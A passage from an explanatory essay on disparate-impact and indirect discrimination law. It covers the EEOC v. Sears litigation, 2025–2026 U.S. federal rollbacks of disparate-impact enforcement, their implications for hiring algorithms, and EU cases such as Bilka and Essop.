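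The trial judge ruled for Sears in 1986, and a divided appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. Both courts faulted the EEOC's statistics for assuming equal interest. The EEOC's main claim was intentional discrimination, so it had to prove its case, while Sears only had to cast doubt on the figures. In practice, the courts accepted choice as an explanation without requiring Sears to measure how much of the gap was due to it.

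The legal scholar Vicki Schultz criticised this reasoning in *Telling Stories About Women and Work* (1990), which examined two decades of cases in which employers made the same argument. Judges who accepted it said that women preferred other jobs, while judges who rejected it tended to say that employers had shut women out, and said little about women's preferences. Schultz objected that both groups treated women's ambitions as fixed before they applied. In her view, employers help to form those ambitions by how they recruit, train and pay people, and by how they treat the first women they hire. A woman who reads that the ideal seller is an aggressive man has a reason to lose interest. Schultz also noted that courts in early race cases had often rejected the claim that Black workers were not interested, because a company's reputation could discourage them from applying.

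Her argument weakens Sears's defence more than it proves the EEOC's claim. Women's lower interest could have come partly from Sears and partly from what they had learned long before. The Boston transit study supports her general point, since the gap between men's and women's pay there nearly halved after the employer changed its rules on leave and overtime. A similar change at Sears, such as a guaranteed minimum wage for commission staff, would have been better evidence of women's interest than the testimony of two historians.

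### The 2025 order and what followed

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". Its aim was to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible, as quoted by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The order required agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. It also required the Attorney General to look for state laws that impose this liability and consider whether federal law overrides them, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

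An order cannot repeal an act of Congress, so its effect depends on which law is involved. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers organisations that receive federal money, such as hospitals and universities. Under Title VI, the ban on disparate impact came from agencies' regulations, which agencies can withdraw. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) withdrew its ban in December 2025. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) followed in June 2026, and the Department of Labor in July (HR Dive, 2026). LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) describes a similar rule from the health department later that month. The housing department proposed removing its rules in January 2026, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

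These changes matter because private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI. If the agencies stop enforcing it, nobody else can do so under that law.

Workers can still sue under Title VII, which covers employment, because Congress put disparate impact into the statute, and many can also use state law. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) therefore warns employers not to ignore the risk. But workers have lost the government's help, because in September 2025 the EEOC told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to Dorsey & Whitney (2025).

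In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, went further and called the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes how the office would change each stage of a claim.

| Stage | Established test | Office of Legal Counsel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the gap | The worker shows that a particular practice causes it | The worker must also show that outside factors or other practices did not |
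| Reason for the practice | The employer proves business necessity | The employer shows that the practice is rational or helpful; tests and background checks count as job-related unless shown otherwise |
| Alternative | The worker shows a less discriminatory one that the employer refuses | The alternative must also be equally effective for the employer |

Under the office's reading, disparate impact matters only as a sign that the employer probably meant to discriminate, so a gap is unlawful only if prejudice explains it. An employer could respond to a claim by saying that women chose to take career breaks, and might also be able to blame expensive childcare, since that too is an outside factor. In that case, employers could defend a gap with the same structural explanation that many people give as a reason to correct it. Duke Power might have won if the court had considered only its diploma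 rule, although its history of open segregation would have been strong evidence of intent.

The office's opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. The EEOC has continued to dismantle its own policies. In October 2026 it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on how employers should treat applicants' criminal records (Colvin 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It has also asked the White House to review a plan to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). In July it had voted to scrap the EEO-1, a yearly report in which larger employers count their staff by race and sex. Without these counts, any gap is harder to show, whatever its cause. *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette 2026) urged readers to use the public comment period to oppose the change.

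Supporters of the order argue that the threat of a lawsuit pushes employers to hire by race, and *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives this argument some support. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because hardly any Black candidates would have been promoted and it feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the candidates who did well. Supporters also say that the Constitution promises equal treatment, not equal results.

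Opponents reply that intent is hard to prove and that many harmful rules have no ill will behind them. They also object that a president should not stop enforcing a law that Congress passed. The Justice Department still allows figures on unequal outcomes as evidence of intent, but this helps little when nobody had a bad motive, as is usually the case with predictive models. The developers of a model that marks down career breaks, for example, may never have thought about women.

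The worry about quotas is also weaker for models than for exams that people have already taken. A company can compare several equally accurate models before using any and pick the one with the smallest gap between groups, without adding points for anyone's race or sex. Employers now have less reason to make that comparison. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the Justice Department's opinion had complicated employers' decisions about whether to keep checking hiring tools for unintended bias.

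### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law has a similar doctrine, *indirect discrimination*. It forbids an apparently neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A claimant must establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none or that the rule is justified.

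The European Court of Justice developed the test in 1986, the year of the Sears trial decision, in a case about the German department store chain Bilka. Bilka gave part-time staff a company pension only if they had worked full-time for at least 15 years. Most part-timers were women. Bilka said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers tended to refuse to work late afternoons and Saturdays. The court held that the company had to show a real business need for the exclusion, and that the women's decision to work part-time did not justify it by itself. But it also held that European law did not require Bilka to design its pension scheme around the difficulties of workers with family duties.

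Britain's Supreme Court ruled most clearly on whether claimants must explain a group difference in *Essop v Home Office* (2017), when the country was still an EU member. Older and ethnic minority civil servants had passed a promotion test less often than others, and nobody knew why. The court ruled that they did not have to explain the gap. The employer would have to justify the test whether the reason was physical, social or unknown. However, it could defeat an individual's claim by showing that the person failed for a personal reason, such as not turning up. A personal choice can therefore count against one person's claim without accounting for the difference between the groups.

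Employers can justify using some features more easily. In *Cadman* (2006) the European court accepted that pay may rise with length of service, although women on average have served for less time. A worker who challenges this, such as a woman with Lisa's career break, must normally produce evidence that raises serious doubts before the employer has to prove that experience improves the work in that particular job.

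EU law also allows preferences between equally qualified people more readily than American law does. In *Marschall* (1997) the court allowed a German state to favour women for promotion in grades where they were under-represented, as long as it considered every candidate individually and a man could still be chosen for other reasons. Lima and colleagues think the model in their experiment, which favoured disadvantaged applicants over others with similar qualifications, would probably be illegal in the United States but might be lawful in the EU.
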